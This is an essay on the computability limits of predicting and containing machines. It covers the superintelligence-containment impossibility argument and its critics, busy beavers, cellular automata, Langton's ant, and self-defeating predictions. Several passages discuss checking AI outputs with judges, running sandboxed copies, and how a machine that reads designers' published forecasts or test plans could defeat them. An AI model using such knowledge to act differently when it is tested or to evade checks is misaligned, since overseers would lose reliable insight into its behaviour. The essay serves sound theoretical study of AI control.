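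Shortly after Alfonseca and colleagues' paper came out, Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk made a similar objection in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). It points out that designers study particular programs, and that a program which prints "I am not dangerous" and then finishes is quite predictable. Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. Similarly, engineers have proved that particular operating systems meet their specifications.

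CSER also rejects Assumption 2, arguing that designers could build even a very capable AI so that it doesn't run arbitrary programs. A person with pencil and paper can also carry out any program, but people choose which calculations to do, and do so for reasons. CSER grants that AI systems may still be hard to predict in practice and may have unintended consequences, which it calls a great potential source of risk.

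I think the reply is right about the logic, but avoiding arbitrary programs is harder than it sounds. Many AI systems now write and run programs as part of their ordinary work. Their designers can still limit what those programs can access, and they can refuse to run any program they cannot clear. A checker doesn't have to classify every program correctly if it may reject some harmless ones. Pérez-Acle proves that any checker whose rules take up *n* bits and that never accepts a harmful program must also reject some harmless program of about *n* bits. But he describes the difficult cases as "adversarial rather than typical", based partly on simulations with 2.2 million random programs.

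Alfonseca and colleagues concede much of this. They accept that approximate methods might make the rate of wrong verdicts as low as anyone likes, though never zero. They also note that people use smartphones every day without any proof that an app won't set off a nuclear war. They doubt that the same confidence would be justified for a superintelligence. They may well be right, but the halting problem applies to smartphones too, so it can't be the reason for treating the two cases differently.

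### Whether the theorem covers intelligence

Another objection is that Rice's theorem may not apply to the properties people most want from an AI system. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (Fox, 2024) defines a trait as any collection of machines. A trait is *semantic* if any two machines that compute the same function either both have it or both lack it, and *syntactic* otherwise. Rice's theorem covers only semantic traits.

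Fox suspects that intelligence is syntactic, because it depends partly on speed. If ChatGPT had taken a year over each reply, people would have been less inclined to call it intelligent, however good the replies were. A programmer can add pointless loops to slow any machine without changing its outputs, so two machines can compute the same function even though only one counts as intelligent. Fox treats morality the same way. A self-driving bus with less than a second to choose between a cliff, a cyclist and an oncoming car may do the worst thing by deliberating too long.

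If Fox is right about speed, Rice's theorem alone doesn't rule out recognising intelligent or moral machines, but doing so may still be impossible. For example, the trait "has an even number of lines and never prints a 7" is syntactic, because adding a blank line to a program can change whether it has the trait without changing its output. A checker for this trait would still have to settle whether any given program ever prints a 7, since anyone can add a blank line to a program with an odd number of lines. Fox also proves that some syntactic traits are undecidable.

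He also agrees that harm is undecidable if it depends only on a machine's outputs, which is how he reads Alfonseca and colleagues. His own definition of a contained machine also forbids leaking secrets while the machine works, for example by writing one on its tape and erasing it before answering. Rice's theorem therefore doesn't apply to containment as he defines it, but a designer who wants a contained machine still has to check its outputs.

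A fixed time limit is more useful, because a checker with enough computing power can determine whether a program does harm within its first billion steps by simulating them.

### Machines built to halt

Designers can also avoid the problem by choosing which programs to write. In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), Melo, Máximo and colleagues accept that no method can tell whether an arbitrary AI system always produces acceptable outputs. They suggest building systems only from parts that provably have the desired property, and joining them only in ways that preserve it. A journal version, *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, followed in 2025.

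Halting is the main example. One layer of a simple neural network does a fixed number of multiplications and additions, so it always finishes, and so does a stack of a hundred layers. If the input always has *L* bits, a designer could in principle run the network on all 2^*L* possible inputs and have a "judge" program decide whether each output is acceptable. Whether the network always gives acceptable outputs is therefore decidable, but checking every input is usually infeasible. A picture of 28 by 28 pixels, each either black or white, allows 2^784, or about 10^236, inputs.

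A more practical suggestion is to run the judge on each output as it appears and substitute a harmless stock reply whenever the judge rejects one. The final output then always meets the judge's standard, but someone still has to write a judge that captures what people want. Melo and colleagues recognise this as the main difficulty.

Loops can undo the guarantee that a program will stop. A chatbot writes its reply piece by piece until it produces an end marker. It might never produce one, so developers limit the number of pieces. An agent that calls the chatbot repeatedly to complete a task adds an outer loop, which needs its own limit. Melo and colleagues propose a counter that forces the whole system into a final state after a set number of steps.

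Halting on every input doesn't by itself make a program checkable, though. For example, a program could take a number *n*, run some other program `m` for *n* steps, and return 1 if `m` has stopped by then and 0 if it hasn't. This program always finishes, but no general method can decide whether it ever returns 1, because that depends on whether `m` halts. So the proposal depends heavily on the fixed input length. Halting also doesn't make a machine safe, since a machine can do serious harm before it halts. Melo and colleagues say that halting makes alignment checkable but doesn't guarantee it.

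### Machines that rewrite themselves

A designer who has checked a machine may have to check it again if the machine changes its own program. In a June 2026 preprint that has not been peer-reviewed, Gumbau Mezquita uses this to try to restore the impossibility result. He describes self-modification as a rule that takes any program and produces its successor, and asks whether an algorithm can tell in advance if a safe program's successor will also be safe.

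He uses Rice's theorem to prove that, for certain rules, no algorithm can decide for every program whether its status, safe or unsafe, is the same before and after the rewrite. From this he concludes that only a system that has stopped changing what it computes can have a lasting certificate of safety.

The proof applies to any computable rewriting rule, provided that what the successor computes depends only on what the present version computes, and that the rule turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one. It also assumes that a machine that never answers is unsafe and that its successor is unsafe too. Gumbau Mezquita concedes that the theorem need not apply if the designers allow only a small, fixed set of changes, although the system then loses some of its ability to improve itself.

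He also concludes more than his theorem supports. He claims that no algorithm can take a program already known to be safe and tell whether its successor will be safe. In his own example, "safe" means that a program answers every input, and the rewrite produces a program that answers only the input 0, so the successor is never safe. The theorem holds in this case, but the undecidable question is whether the present version is safe, which he assumes is already known.

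The claim is true for other rewriting rules. The designers of a self-modifying system can at least try to choose a rule whose effects they understand.

Gumbau Mezquita also argues against Melo and colleagues' suggestion of checking finite machines one at a time. He cites a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950, which implies that no algorithm can recognise every statement that holds in all finite structures, however large. The theorem would matter to someone who wanted a guarantee covering computers of every possible size. It doesn't stop a designer from checking one computer of a known size, although he points out that even this can take far too long.

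### Ten lines that nobody can predict

Particular programs can be very hard to predict too, including short ones written without any intention to cause trouble. Goldbach's conjecture states that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, as 10 is the sum of 3 and 7. This program looks for an exception:

```
n = 4
repeat:
    found = no
    for p from 2 to n - 2:
        if p and n - p are both prime:
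            found = yes
    if found = no:
        print n
        stop
    n = n + 2
```

A ten-line program can check each even number greater than 2 in turn and halt only if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture says there is no such number. Nobody has proved the conjecture or found an exception, so nobody knows whether the program ever stops, even though its designer can understand every line and it has no hidden starting conditions or element of chance.

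Pérez-Acle makes the same search take a forbidden action if it finds an exception, so the program is safe exactly if the conjecture is true. Tests of up to a million steps found nothing wrong, as one would expect whether or not an exception exists much further on. Running the program for long enough will reveal an exception if there is one, but only a proof can show that there is none. A mathematician might find a proof next year, and the program would then be completely predictable.

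### Busy beavers

The busy beaver problem, which Tibor Radó introduced in 1962, shows how quickly such difficulties appear as machines get larger. The busy beaver value *S*(*n*) is the largest number of steps that any Turing machine with *n* states and two symbols takes before it halts, starting on a blank tape. It excludes machines that never halt.

Anyone who knows *S*(*n*) can determine whether an *n*-state machine halts on a blank tape by running it for *S*(*n*) steps. If it is still running after that, it will never halt. An algorithm that computed *S*(*n*) for every *n* would therefore solve the halting problem, so no such algorithm exists. But each value is a whole number that people may be able to find.

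A five-state machine has only ten rules, one for each combination of state and symbol. In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found one that halts after 47,176,870 steps. In 2024 an online collaboration proved that no other five-state machine runs longer and then halts. Their proof, described in *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025), goes through 181,385,789 machines and decides whether each one halts. They wrote it in Coq, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof. The result was the first new busy beaver value in more than 40 years.

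Alfonseca and colleagues used the five-state case as an illustration in 2021, when about 40 machines were still unresolved. They reasoned that if people couldn't settle such tiny machines, a superintelligence would be harder still. The illustration is weaker now that people have settled them. The comparison was also slightly unfair, because finding a busy beaver value requires dealing with every machine of a given size, including the most awkward ones, while a designer needs to deal with only one and can try to pick one that is easy to understand.

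But success with five states doesn't mean that the same methods will work for every size. Alfonseca and colleagues infer from Radó's proof that a method for deciding the *n*-state case has to become more complex without limit as *n* grows. In 2010 Pavel Kropitz found a machine with only six states that takes more than 10^36,534 steps to halt.

### Real computers have finite memory

All of these proofs rely on unlimited memory, which no real computer has. A computer with *M* bits of storage in total has 2^*M* possible states. If it is deterministic and receives no further input, it will loop for ever once it returns to an earlier state. Within 2^*M* steps it must either halt or repeat a state, so running it for that long settles whether it halts. The halting problem is therefore decidable for real computers.

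This helps with very small machines. A controller with 20 bits of memory has 1,048,576 states, and a laptop can check them all almost instantly. A controller with 300 bits, which is less than 38 bytes, has about 2 × 10^90 states. A computer that checked a billion of them per second could take 2 × 10^81 seconds, while the universe is about 4 × 10^17 seconds old.

The obstacle is mainly time rather than memory, because a checker can detect a loop without storing every state it has seen. It can run two copies of the machine, one twice as fast as the other, and if both are later in the same state, the machine is in a loop. Melo and colleagues recognise the problem of time and suggest that designers aim for something like 2^80 steps rather than 2^1,000,000. But even 2^80 steps would take about 38 million years at a billion steps per second.

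Sometimes a designer can tell that a program halts without going through its states. A program that counts down from 2^300 − 1 and stops at zero needs a 300-bit counter, which passes through about 2 × 10^90 values. Nobody could watch it finish, but it clearly halts because the number gets smaller at every step.

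## When the fastest way to know is to run the machine

Some very long computations, such as the countdown from 2^300 − 1, are easy to predict because the program does the same simple thing at every step. Other programs have no visible pattern. Their designers may know that they will halt, and even after how many steps, without knowing what they will print. Running the program always gives the answer, but a designer would prefer a faster method.

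### No predictor is faster than every program

Suppose a company sells a program called `quick(p, x)`, which reports whether program `p` answers "yes" to input `x` within *t* steps. So far this is perfectly possible, since `quick` could run `p` for *t* steps and see. But the company also claims that `quick` is always right and needs far fewer than *t* steps. A customer could then write this program:

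```
opposite(p):
    if quick(p, p) = yes:
        return no
    else:
        return yes
```

When `opposite` runs on its own text, it calls `quick` once, then returns "no" if `quick` predicts "yes" and "yes" if `quick` predicts anything else. This takes only slightly longer than running `quick` itself, so `opposite` halts well within *t* steps, and `quick` is wrong about what it returns.

This is the diagonal argument from the halting problem with a clock added. Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved the general result, the time hierarchy theorem, in 1965. The time limit has to grow with the length *n* of the input, for instance as *n*², so that a few extra steps don't matter for long inputs. The standard form of the theorem is that for any reasonable limit *f*(*n*), there is a yes-or-no question that some Turing machine can answer in about *f*(*n*) log *f*(*n*) steps but none can answer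 in substantially fewer than *f*(*n*).

The theorem is about the number of steps a prediction takes rather than the time, so somebody with a faster computer can still get the answer first by carrying out the same steps. Like the halting problem, it concerns only predictors that have to work for every program, so there may be an easy shortcut for predicting a machine that nobody built to defeat predictors.

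### Rule 30

In the early 1980s the physicist Stephen Wolfram suggested that many systems cannot be predicted with significantly less computation than it takes to run them, even though nobody designed them to be hard to predict. He called these systems *computationally irreducible*.

His favourite examples are cellular automata. The simplest kind is a row of cells, each black (1) or white (0). A rule sets each cell's next colour based on its current colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can be coloured in eight ways, and a rule assigns black or white to each, so there are 2^8 = 256 of these elementary rules.

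Under Rule 30, you look at whether the left neighbour is black, and whether at least one of the other two cells (the cell itself and its right neighbour) is black. If exactly one of these is true, the cell becomes black. Starting from a single black cell, the first five rows are:

```
        1
      1 1 1
    1 1 0 0 1
  1 1 0 1 1 1 1
1 1 0 0 1 0 0 0 1
```

The column down the middle begins 1, 1, 0, 1, 1 and looks random from then on. Wolfram (2019), in *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes*, reports that its first billion cells include 500,025,038 black ones and never settle into a repeating pattern. He offered $30,000 in prizes for answers to three questions: whether the column ever becomes periodic, whether the two colours are equally common in the long run, and whether computing the *n*th cell takes work at least proportional to *n*, which is a question about irreducibility.

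Rule 150 shows what a shortcut would look like. Its pattern also grows from a single black cell, and its middle column is all black. To find the colour of the cell just beside the middle in row *n*, counting the starting row as row 1, you write *n* in binary and count the zeros at the end. The cell is black if the count is odd and white if it is even. In binary, 1,000,000 ends in six zeros, so the cell in the millionth row is white. This method requires checking at most 20 binary digits, whereas running the rule that far would take about a trillion cell updates.

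The two rules differ by one term. If *p*, *q* and *r* are the three cells from left to right, Rule 150 makes the new cell black when *p* + *q* + *r* is odd, and Rule 30 does so when *p* + *q* + *r* + *qr* is odd. The extra term *qr* makes the known algebraic methods fail.

Wolfram strongly suspects that Rule 30 is irreducible, but nobody has proved it. He has tried statistical tests and neural networks on the middle column and found no regularity. *Diagonal Periods and Newton Supports of Rules 30, 86 and 135* (2026) rules out some simple shortcuts. The formula for Rule 150 amounts to a machine with a handful of internal states that reads the binary digits of *n* from the last to the first. A machine of that type would need at least 8,191 states to produce the middle column of Rule 30. Nobody even knows whether the column eventually becomes periodic. Condrey (2026), in *Finite Configurations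 Cannot Generate a Constant Trace in Rule 30*, proved that no column ever becomes permanently black or permanently white, but his result does not cover a column that alternates between the two.

Failing to find a shortcut is weak evidence that none exists. Mathematicians long assumed that nobody could compute a distant digit of π without computing all the earlier ones, until Simon Plouffe found a way in 1995 (although it still takes a lot of work). Parts of the Rule 30 pattern are also orderly enough to allow shortcuts. Rowland (2006), in *Local Nested Structure in Rule 30*, computed the cells down to row 2^40, about a trillion rows, on the 121 rightmost diagonals that aren't all white. Nobody could do this by filling in the whole triangle.

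Even if the answer to Wolfram's third question is yes, a bigger shortcut may be possible than the word "irreducible" suggests. Running the rule for *n* rows takes about *n*² cell updates, but somebody might still find a method that gets the millionth cell in a million steps instead of a trillion.

### Rule 110

Under Rule 110, a white cell turns black if its right neighbour is black, and a black cell turns white if both its neighbours are black. All other cells stay the same. *A Concrete View of Rule 110 Computation* (Cook, 2009) shows how to translate any Turing machine into a starting row, with a central pattern for the tape and a repeating pattern on either side. Rule 110 then carries out the machine's computation, so it is universal.

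Cook originally thought that the translation slowed the machine down exponentially, but Turlough Neary and Damien Woods found a much faster translation. According to *Small weakly universal Turing machines* (2007), Rule 110 can carry out *t* steps of a Turing machine in time that grows roughly as *t*³ log *t*. A general method for jumping far ahead in Rule 110 would therefore also jump far ahead in any program, which the time hierarchy theorem rules out.

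Neary and Woods also proved that predicting Rule 110 is *P-complete*. The problem is to find the colour of a given cell after *t* steps from a given starting row. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the input's length. A problem in P is P-complete if every other problem in P can easily be translated into it. *The complexity of small universal Turing machines* (2011) explains that a very fast parallel method for predicting Rule 110 would give one for everything in P. The time it took would grow only as a power of the logarithm of *t*, with a reasonable number of processors. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists, but they haven't proved it.

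P-completeness doesn't rule out methods that save a good deal of work without being very fast in the technical sense. Some descriptions overstate the result. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025), for example, claims that finding a cell's state under Rule 110 requires simulating each step in sequence, "without shortcuts".

Both results also concern all possible starting rows, whereas Wolfram's questions about Rule 30 concern only the row with one black cell. Even if somebody proved that Rule 30 is universal, as he expects, that would only show that it can run any program given the right starting row. There might still be a shortcut for predicting the pattern that grows from one black cell.

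### Langton's ant

A machine can also be hard to predict for a while and then become easy. In 1986 the computer scientist Christopher Langton described an imaginary ant that walks on an endless grid of black and white squares. The ant turns right on a white square and left on a black one, then flips the square's colour and moves forward one square.

*How Long Can the Escaping Ant Be Confined?* (Etse, 2026) describes what the ant does on a grid that starts all white. For about 500 steps the ant makes symmetrical patterns. Then it wanders erratically until around step 10,000, when it suddenly begins to repeat a cycle of 104 steps. Each cycle moves it two squares diagonally, so it builds an endless diagonal band called the highway.

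The highway isn't apparent from the rule, and people know about it from running the ant. Once the highway has started, the ant's path is easy to predict. Between step 10,000 and step 1,050,000, the ant goes through 10,000 cycles and moves 20,000 squares sideways and 20,000 up or down. But somebody has to run the ant for the first 10,000 steps to find out when the highway begins and which direction it takes.

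In every simulation so far that started with a finite number of black squares, the ant has ended up on a highway. *Ants on the highway* (2024) reports that adding one black square near the ant usually produces a disordered phase lasting 1,000 to 100,000 steps. Nobody has proved that the highway always appears. *Sideways on the highways* (2025) gives a reason for caution, because it reports that two related ants, which use more colours, build highways from some finite starting patterns but not from others.

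*Complexity of Langton's Ant* (Gajardo, Moreira and Goles, 2002) showed that the ant can calculate anything a logic circuit can, given a suitable starting pattern of black squares. If the pattern can contain infinitely many black squares, the ant can run any program. So no general method can answer every question about the ant.

Some questions about it still have short answers. For example, the ant can never stay inside a bounded region for ever, whatever the starting pattern, and the proof doesn't require running it:

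1. Suppose the ant does stay in a bounded region. Then it visits some squares again and again without end. Take the top row of these squares, and the rightmost square in that row. After some point the ant never visits the square above it or the square to its right.
2. The ant makes a quarter turn at every step, so its moves alternate between horizontal and vertical. On a grid coloured like a chessboard, it therefore always enters the dark squares horizontally and the light ones vertically, or the other way round.
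3. If the ant enters the corner square horizontally, it must come from the left and leave downwards, which is a right turn. But it flips the square's colour, so on the next visit it turns left and goes up, which contradicts step 1.
4. If it enters vertically, it must come from below and leave to the left. On the next visit it turns right instead, and again leaves the region.

Etse also worked out how long the ant can stay in certain regions. In a strip two squares high and *n* squares long, it can take at most 6(*n* − 1) steps before it leaves, however the squares are coloured. For a strip ten squares long, the limit is 54 steps.

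The philosopher Mark Bedau (1997) calls behaviour like the highway *weakly emergent*, meaning that it is a large-scale feature that can be derived from the system's parts, rules and starting conditions, but only by simulation. The definition describes the designer's position well, but it is hard to know when something meets it. Someone might still find a quicker way to derive the highway, just as someone found a short proof that the ant escapes.

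### Chaos is a different problem

The starting states of the ant and Rule 30 are known exactly. In a chaotic system, by contrast, prediction fails because the starting state isn't known precisely enough. Small errors in it grow exponentially, so the forecast eventually becomes useless, however much computing power is available.

The time this takes is called the prediction horizon, and Ganguly (2025), in *Dual Computational Horizons*, gives a standard formula for it. If the initial error is *δ* and errors grow at rate *λ* (the Lyapunov exponent), the error after time *t* is about *δe*^(*λt*). The forecast fails when the error reaches the largest size that the forecaster can tolerate, *Δ*. Solving for *t* gives:

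*t* = (1/*λ*) ln(*Δ*/*δ*)

In the pinball example from AI Impacts, the error grows about fivefold at each bounce, so *λ* = ln 5, or about 1.61 per bounce. An atom is about 10^−10 metres across. If the round bumpers are 2.5 centimetres across, then *Δ*/*δ* is 2.5 × 10^8, whose natural logarithm is about 19.3. Dividing by 1.61 gives 12 bounces for an error the width of an atom to grow to the width of a bumper.

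Measuring the ball's position more precisely helps little, because the number of bounces we can predict grows only with the logarithm of the precision. A measurement a thousand times more precise adds ln 1,000 / ln 5, or about four bounces. To predict 24 bounces, we would need to know the position to within 4 × 10^−19 metres, far less than the width of a proton.

A chaotic system can still have an exact shortcut for predicting its behaviour. One such system starts with a number between 0 and 1, doubles it, drops the whole-number part, and repeats. Any error doubles at each step, so if you know the starting number to only 50 binary digits, you know nothing useful after 50 steps. But if you know all its binary digits, you can find the result of a thousand steps by deleting the first thousand digits after the point. Rule 30 has no known shortcut, even when its starting state is known exactly.

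A digital machine stores its state exactly, so its designer can often avoid the problem of chaos by copying that state. The problem returns when the machine takes readings from the physical world, because predicting the machine then depends on predicting those readings.

### Asking for less detail

Physicists can predict the pressure and temperature of air, even though nobody can predict the path of a single molecule for long. The physicists Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld asked in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* (2004) whether cellular automata can be predicted in the same way. If so, a system might be irreducible in its details but easy to predict in outline.

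They used a method called coarse-graining, dividing the row into blocks of *N* cells and summarising each block with a single symbol. They then looked for a simpler rule that acts on these symbols. The rule passes the test if, for every starting row, running the original automaton for *N* steps and then summarising gives the same result as summarising first and running the simpler rule for one step.

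They found coarse descriptions of this kind for 240 of the 256 elementary rules. The 16 failures are Rules 30, 45, 106 and 154 and their mirror images and colour reversals. These failures may just reflect a lack of computing power, since there are 65,534 non-trivial ways to summarise blocks of four cells as black or white, but more than four billion for blocks of five.

One success is Rule 146, which produces a seemingly random pattern. Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped its cells into blocks of three and called a block black only if all three cells were black. The blocks then follow Rule 128, under which a cell stays black only if it and both its neighbours are black, so solid black stretches shrink steadily from both ends. A stretch of 3,000 black cells on a white background is 1,000 blocks long and loses two blocks at each coarse step. It will be gone after 500 coarse steps, or 1,500 ordinary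 ones, whatever complicated patterns appear around it.

Their longer paper, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems* (2006), includes Rule 184, a simple model of one-lane traffic. A car moves forward if the space ahead is empty and otherwise waits. The coarse version groups the cells in pairs and uses three symbols, for empty road, moving traffic and jams. It shows where the jams go without tracking individual cars.

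The figure of 240 makes coarse-graining look more powerful than it is, since many of the 256 rules were already simple. The most important case is Rule 110, the only elementary rule that Israeli and Goldenfeld knew had been proved universal. The only simple coarse description they found for it depends on the fact that Rule 110 never produces the pattern 01010. If a block of five cells counts as black only when it shows that pattern, every block is white after the first step and stays white, so the prediction is perfect but gives almost no information about the original cells. They found a more informative description of another universal automaton, which has 14 possible states per cell. Its coarse version tracks three kinds of lasting structure and ignores the rest.

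A designer may find the result for Rule 110 more useful than a physicist would. If the pattern 01010 triggered an explosion, the designer would only have to check that the starting row didn't contain it. The pattern could never appear later, even though the machine can run any program.

But the coarse description has to answer the designer's question. A summary of a rocket's flight by its average speed would have left out the one number that overflowed on Ariane 5. The system also limits the choice of description, because most ways of summarising the blocks don't lead to a consistent rule.

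### Typical machines and worst cases

Designers can also object that the time hierarchy theorem and P-completeness are about worst cases. An engineer rarely needs a predictor that works for every program or every starting row. A program that sorts a million names may make 20 million comparisons, but its designer knows beforehand that the names will come out in alphabetical order. Some methods can even find the name in the 500,000th place without sorting the rest.

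*Prediction* (2010) seems to contradict this by stating that most dynamical systems are irreducible, meaning that a system chosen at random from all possible ones is irreducible with probability 1. But engineers usually pick designs they have some way of understanding, and these are a tiny and very unusual part of all possible machines.

This reply works best for machines whose code people wrote line by line. Training a neural network rewards good answers and usually does nothing to make the calculation easy to follow. The resulting network is hardly a random choice either, but its designers can't assume there is a shortcut to predicting its behaviour just because they built it.

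### Running a copy first

Even if a machine's behaviour is irreducible, meaning that there is no shortcut to predicting it, its designer can run a copy first and see what happens. The copy goes through every step that the original will, so this method saves no steps. *Nontrivial Turmites are Turing-universal* (2017) notes that predicting *t* steps by simple simulation takes time proportional to *t*. The prediction is exact if the copy has the same starting state, the same inputs and enough time.

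The starting state includes everything that can affect the result, such as the memory's contents, the settings and the numbers the machine uses to make random choices. It also includes the timing of parallel threads, which is why a copy of the chess program Stockfish may play differently from the original. If a machine learns while in use, a copy made last week may already behave differently from it.

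The inputs are often harder to get. Ariane 5's engineers at least knew the planned flight path. A chatbot's developers don't know what people will ask it next month, although they can replay old conversations through a new model and hope that future ones will be similar. Inputs are harder still to get when the machine's own actions affect them. When a self-driving car brakes, the driver behind reacts, and the car's cameras record the reaction. To run a copy of the car's software through the next minute, the designer also needs a simulation of the road and everyone on it.

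The copy also has to finish early enough for somebody to act on the result. If a task takes the original ten minutes, a copy on a computer ten times as fast finishes in one, which leaves nine minutes to look at the result and stop the original. A copy that runs at the same speed needs a head start. If a controller must react to a sensor within a few milliseconds, there may be no time for a faster copy or a head start. If the output can wait, the designer can hold it back until somebody has checked it, and doesn't need a copy.

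When designers run a copy of a machine to check for dangerous behaviour, it is harder to give the copy the same inputs as the original. They have to cut the copy off from anything it could damage, so if it sends an order to a supplier and waits for confirmation, it will get no reply. Someone has to write a stand-in for the supplier, and the prediction may be wrong if the stand-in's replies differ from the real supplier's.

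## Predictions that the machine learns of or must make about itself

Designers who run a copy of a machine to see what the original will do usually assume that the original never receives the result. If it does, the prediction becomes an input that the copy didn't have.

Suppose an engineer builds a lamp with two buttons, marked "lit" and "dark", for predicting what the lamp will do at noon. The lamp lights at noon if someone has pressed "dark" and stays dark otherwise, so whichever button a person presses, the prediction is wrong. But the engineer can press "lit", write "dark" in a notebook and be right. The lamp's behaviour is easy to understand, and only predictions entered into the lamp have to fail.

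Dorst's *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability* describes a similar device with a red light and a green one. Even a predictor that knew all the laws of nature and a complete past state of the universe, and had unlimited computing power, would fail if somebody fed its prediction into the device. Measurement errors don't explain the failure, because an engineer can build the device so that small errors don't affect which light comes on. A predictor outside the universe would succeed, because its predictions would never reach the device.

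Rummens and Cuypers (2009) write the problem as an equation in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*. Let *P* be the announced prediction and *A* what the lamp does, with 1 for lit and 0 for dark. The prediction is right if *P* = *A*, but the wiring makes *A* = 1 − *P*. A correct prediction would therefore need *P* = 1 − *P*, which neither 0 nor 1 satisfies. A private prediction *Q* only has to satisfy *Q* = 1 − *P*, which is always possible.

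Knowing more doesn't help the predictor announce a correct prediction. Suppose it announces 0 whenever it can't find an answer. Everyone, including the predictor, can then work out that the lamp will light, but announcing 1 would make that prediction wrong.

Most predictions have almost no effect on what they predict. As Rummens and Cuypers point out, an astronomer who calculates Jupiter's orbit can ignore the calculation's gravitational pull on Jupiter. A designer can likewise ignore a prediction's effect on the machine as long as the machine can neither receive the prediction nor work it out.

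### Contrarians that work out the prediction

Philosophers came to this problem through arguments about free will. In 1950 Karl Popper argued that no predictor could completely predict its own future, even in a world of strict laws. According to Rummens and Cuypers, two of his three arguments assume that a physical predictor can't contain a full description of itself, including its own act of describing. The third uses Gödel's work on the limits of proof and concerns a computer that has to predict whether it will later be able to answer a particular question about its own consistency. Rummens and Cuypers reply that a programmer could make the computer return an error message whenever it receives such a question, which would be easy to predict.

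Donald MacKay argued in 1960 that a person's choice is "logically indeterminate" for that person until they make it. Suppose a scientist who can read every detail of your brain predicts that you will choose porridge over prunes, and shows you the forecast. The scientist worked it out for a brain that hadn't read it, and reading it might change your mind. MacKay was right about this, but he also held that a prediction is true only if it would hold whether or not the person learned of it and believed it. Rummens and Cuypers object that, by this standard, no statement about what people will do is true or false. In the ordinary sense of "true", a scientist's forecast can be true if the scientist keeps it secret.

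Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, tried to show that even the forecast in the drawer can fail. He considered a person or computer that wants above all to defy a predictor, has the same information as the predictor, and has enough computing power to draw the same conclusions. He argued as follows:

1. Suppose the predictor's information implies that the contrarian will choose option *a*, and that this is true.
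2. The contrarian has the same information, so it works out the same prediction.
3. It then chooses something else, so the prediction is false, which contradicts step 1.

Scriven concluded that the information must imply either a false prediction or none at all. He thought it would be simple to program a computer to behave this way. If the computer lacked the predictor's information, it could choose at random, and with ten options the predictor would have a one in ten chance of being right.

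The predictor can't succeed by working out a prediction and then reversing it. The philosopher David Lewis and his co-author Jane Richardson explained in 1966 that however many times the predictor reverses its prediction, the contrarian copies the last one and does the opposite.

Lewis and Richardson, in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, found a different fault in the argument. To predict the contrarian, the predictor has to work through the contrarian's calculations, which include an attempt to work through the predictor's. Suppose that each needs one more step than the other has available. A predictor with 1,001 steps can finish against a contrarian with 1,000, but a contrarian needs 1,002 steps to finish against that predictor. They can't both finish, however many steps each has. If only the predictor finishes, its prediction is right, and if only the contrarian finishes, the predictor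 can only guess.

Scriven's argument works only if the predictor and the contrarian can both finish their calculations, and Lewis and Richardson saw no reason to think that they could. They suspected that an ambiguity hid this problem. For every contrarian there could be a predictor with enough computing time, and vice versa, but it doesn't follow that some predictor and contrarian both have enough time against each other. They also considered a contrarian that calculates for as long as it needs. If the predictor did the same, neither would ever stop.

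Rummens and Cuypers answer that speed doesn't matter if the predictor has to commit to a prediction at a definite time, say an hour before the contrarian acts. This works if the contrarian sees the prediction during that hour, but the case is then the same as the lamp. If the prediction stays secret, Lewis and Richardson's objection still applies.

This helps designers, who usually decide how long a machine may compute and what it can read. They can give themselves more computing time than the machine and hide their predictions from it. Lewis and Richardson accept that for any given predictor there could be a contrarian it can't predict, much as the time hierarchy theorem would suggest, but a designer doesn't have to build that contrarian. Predictions are harder to keep secret if the machine reads the public internet and its designers publish their forecasts and test plans there.

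### Announcements that come true

Two papers from 1954 showed that a public prediction can still come true when people react to it, provided that their reaction varies continuously with the number announced. The economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani studied forecasts of prices and other social events, and Herbert Simon studied election polls.

Suppose a navigation app announces what share of drivers will take a bridge this evening. The more traffic it announces, the more drivers choose another route. If it announces a share *x*, the share that actually takes the bridge is 0.9 − 0.5*x*. Announcing 70% brings only 55% of drivers to the bridge, and announcing 55% brings 62.5%. A correct announcement has to satisfy

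*x* = 0.9 − 0.5*x*

so 1.5*x* = 0.9 and *x* = 0.6. If the app announces 60%, then 60% of drivers take the bridge.

The designers can approach the correct figure, 60%, without knowing the formula. If they start by announcing 70% and then announce each evening what happened the evening before, the announcements are 70, 55, 62.5, 58.75 and so on, each half as far from 60 as the one before. This works because the drivers' reaction is mild. If the drivers reacted more strongly, a correct announcement would still exist, but each announcement could be further from it than the last.

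In general, some announcement of a single share will be correct if the actual share varies continuously with the announced share. An announcement of 0 can't be too high and an announcement of 1 can't be too low, so a curve of the actual share against the announced share must meet the line where the two are equal. For several shares at once, Simon's proof uses Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which extends the same idea to more dimensions.

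This result does not apply to the lamp because the lamp can only be lit or dark. Suppose the engineer changes it so that people can announce any probability *x* that it will light, and it then lights with probability 1 − *x*. An announcement of 50% is now correct. Scriven missed this when he argued that a contrarian can falsify statistical predictions just as easily as exact ones. He proposed that if somebody predicts that the contrarian will make a certain kind of choice *r*% of the time, the contrarian should make it (100 − *r*)% of the time, but a prediction of 50% would then be correct.

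To defeat every announcement, a machine's response must change abruptly at some point as the announced probability changes. An example is a lamp that lights whenever the announced probability of its lighting is below 50%, and otherwise stays dark. Scriven thought that voters' responses sometimes change abruptly too. Suppose a candidate gets 55% of the vote if the forecast has him losing or tied, but 45% if it has him winning, because some supporters wanted only to encourage him. Then no forecast can be right. Scriven also pointed out that the pollster, unlike the voters, knows how they would vote without a forecast and how they react to one. A rich contrarian who bought the same information could upset the result.

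An exact match may also be impossible because the number of drivers on the bridge must be a whole number. If seven drivers use the app, the share on the bridge can be 4/7 or 5/7 but not 60%. With a million drivers, the rounding makes no practical difference.

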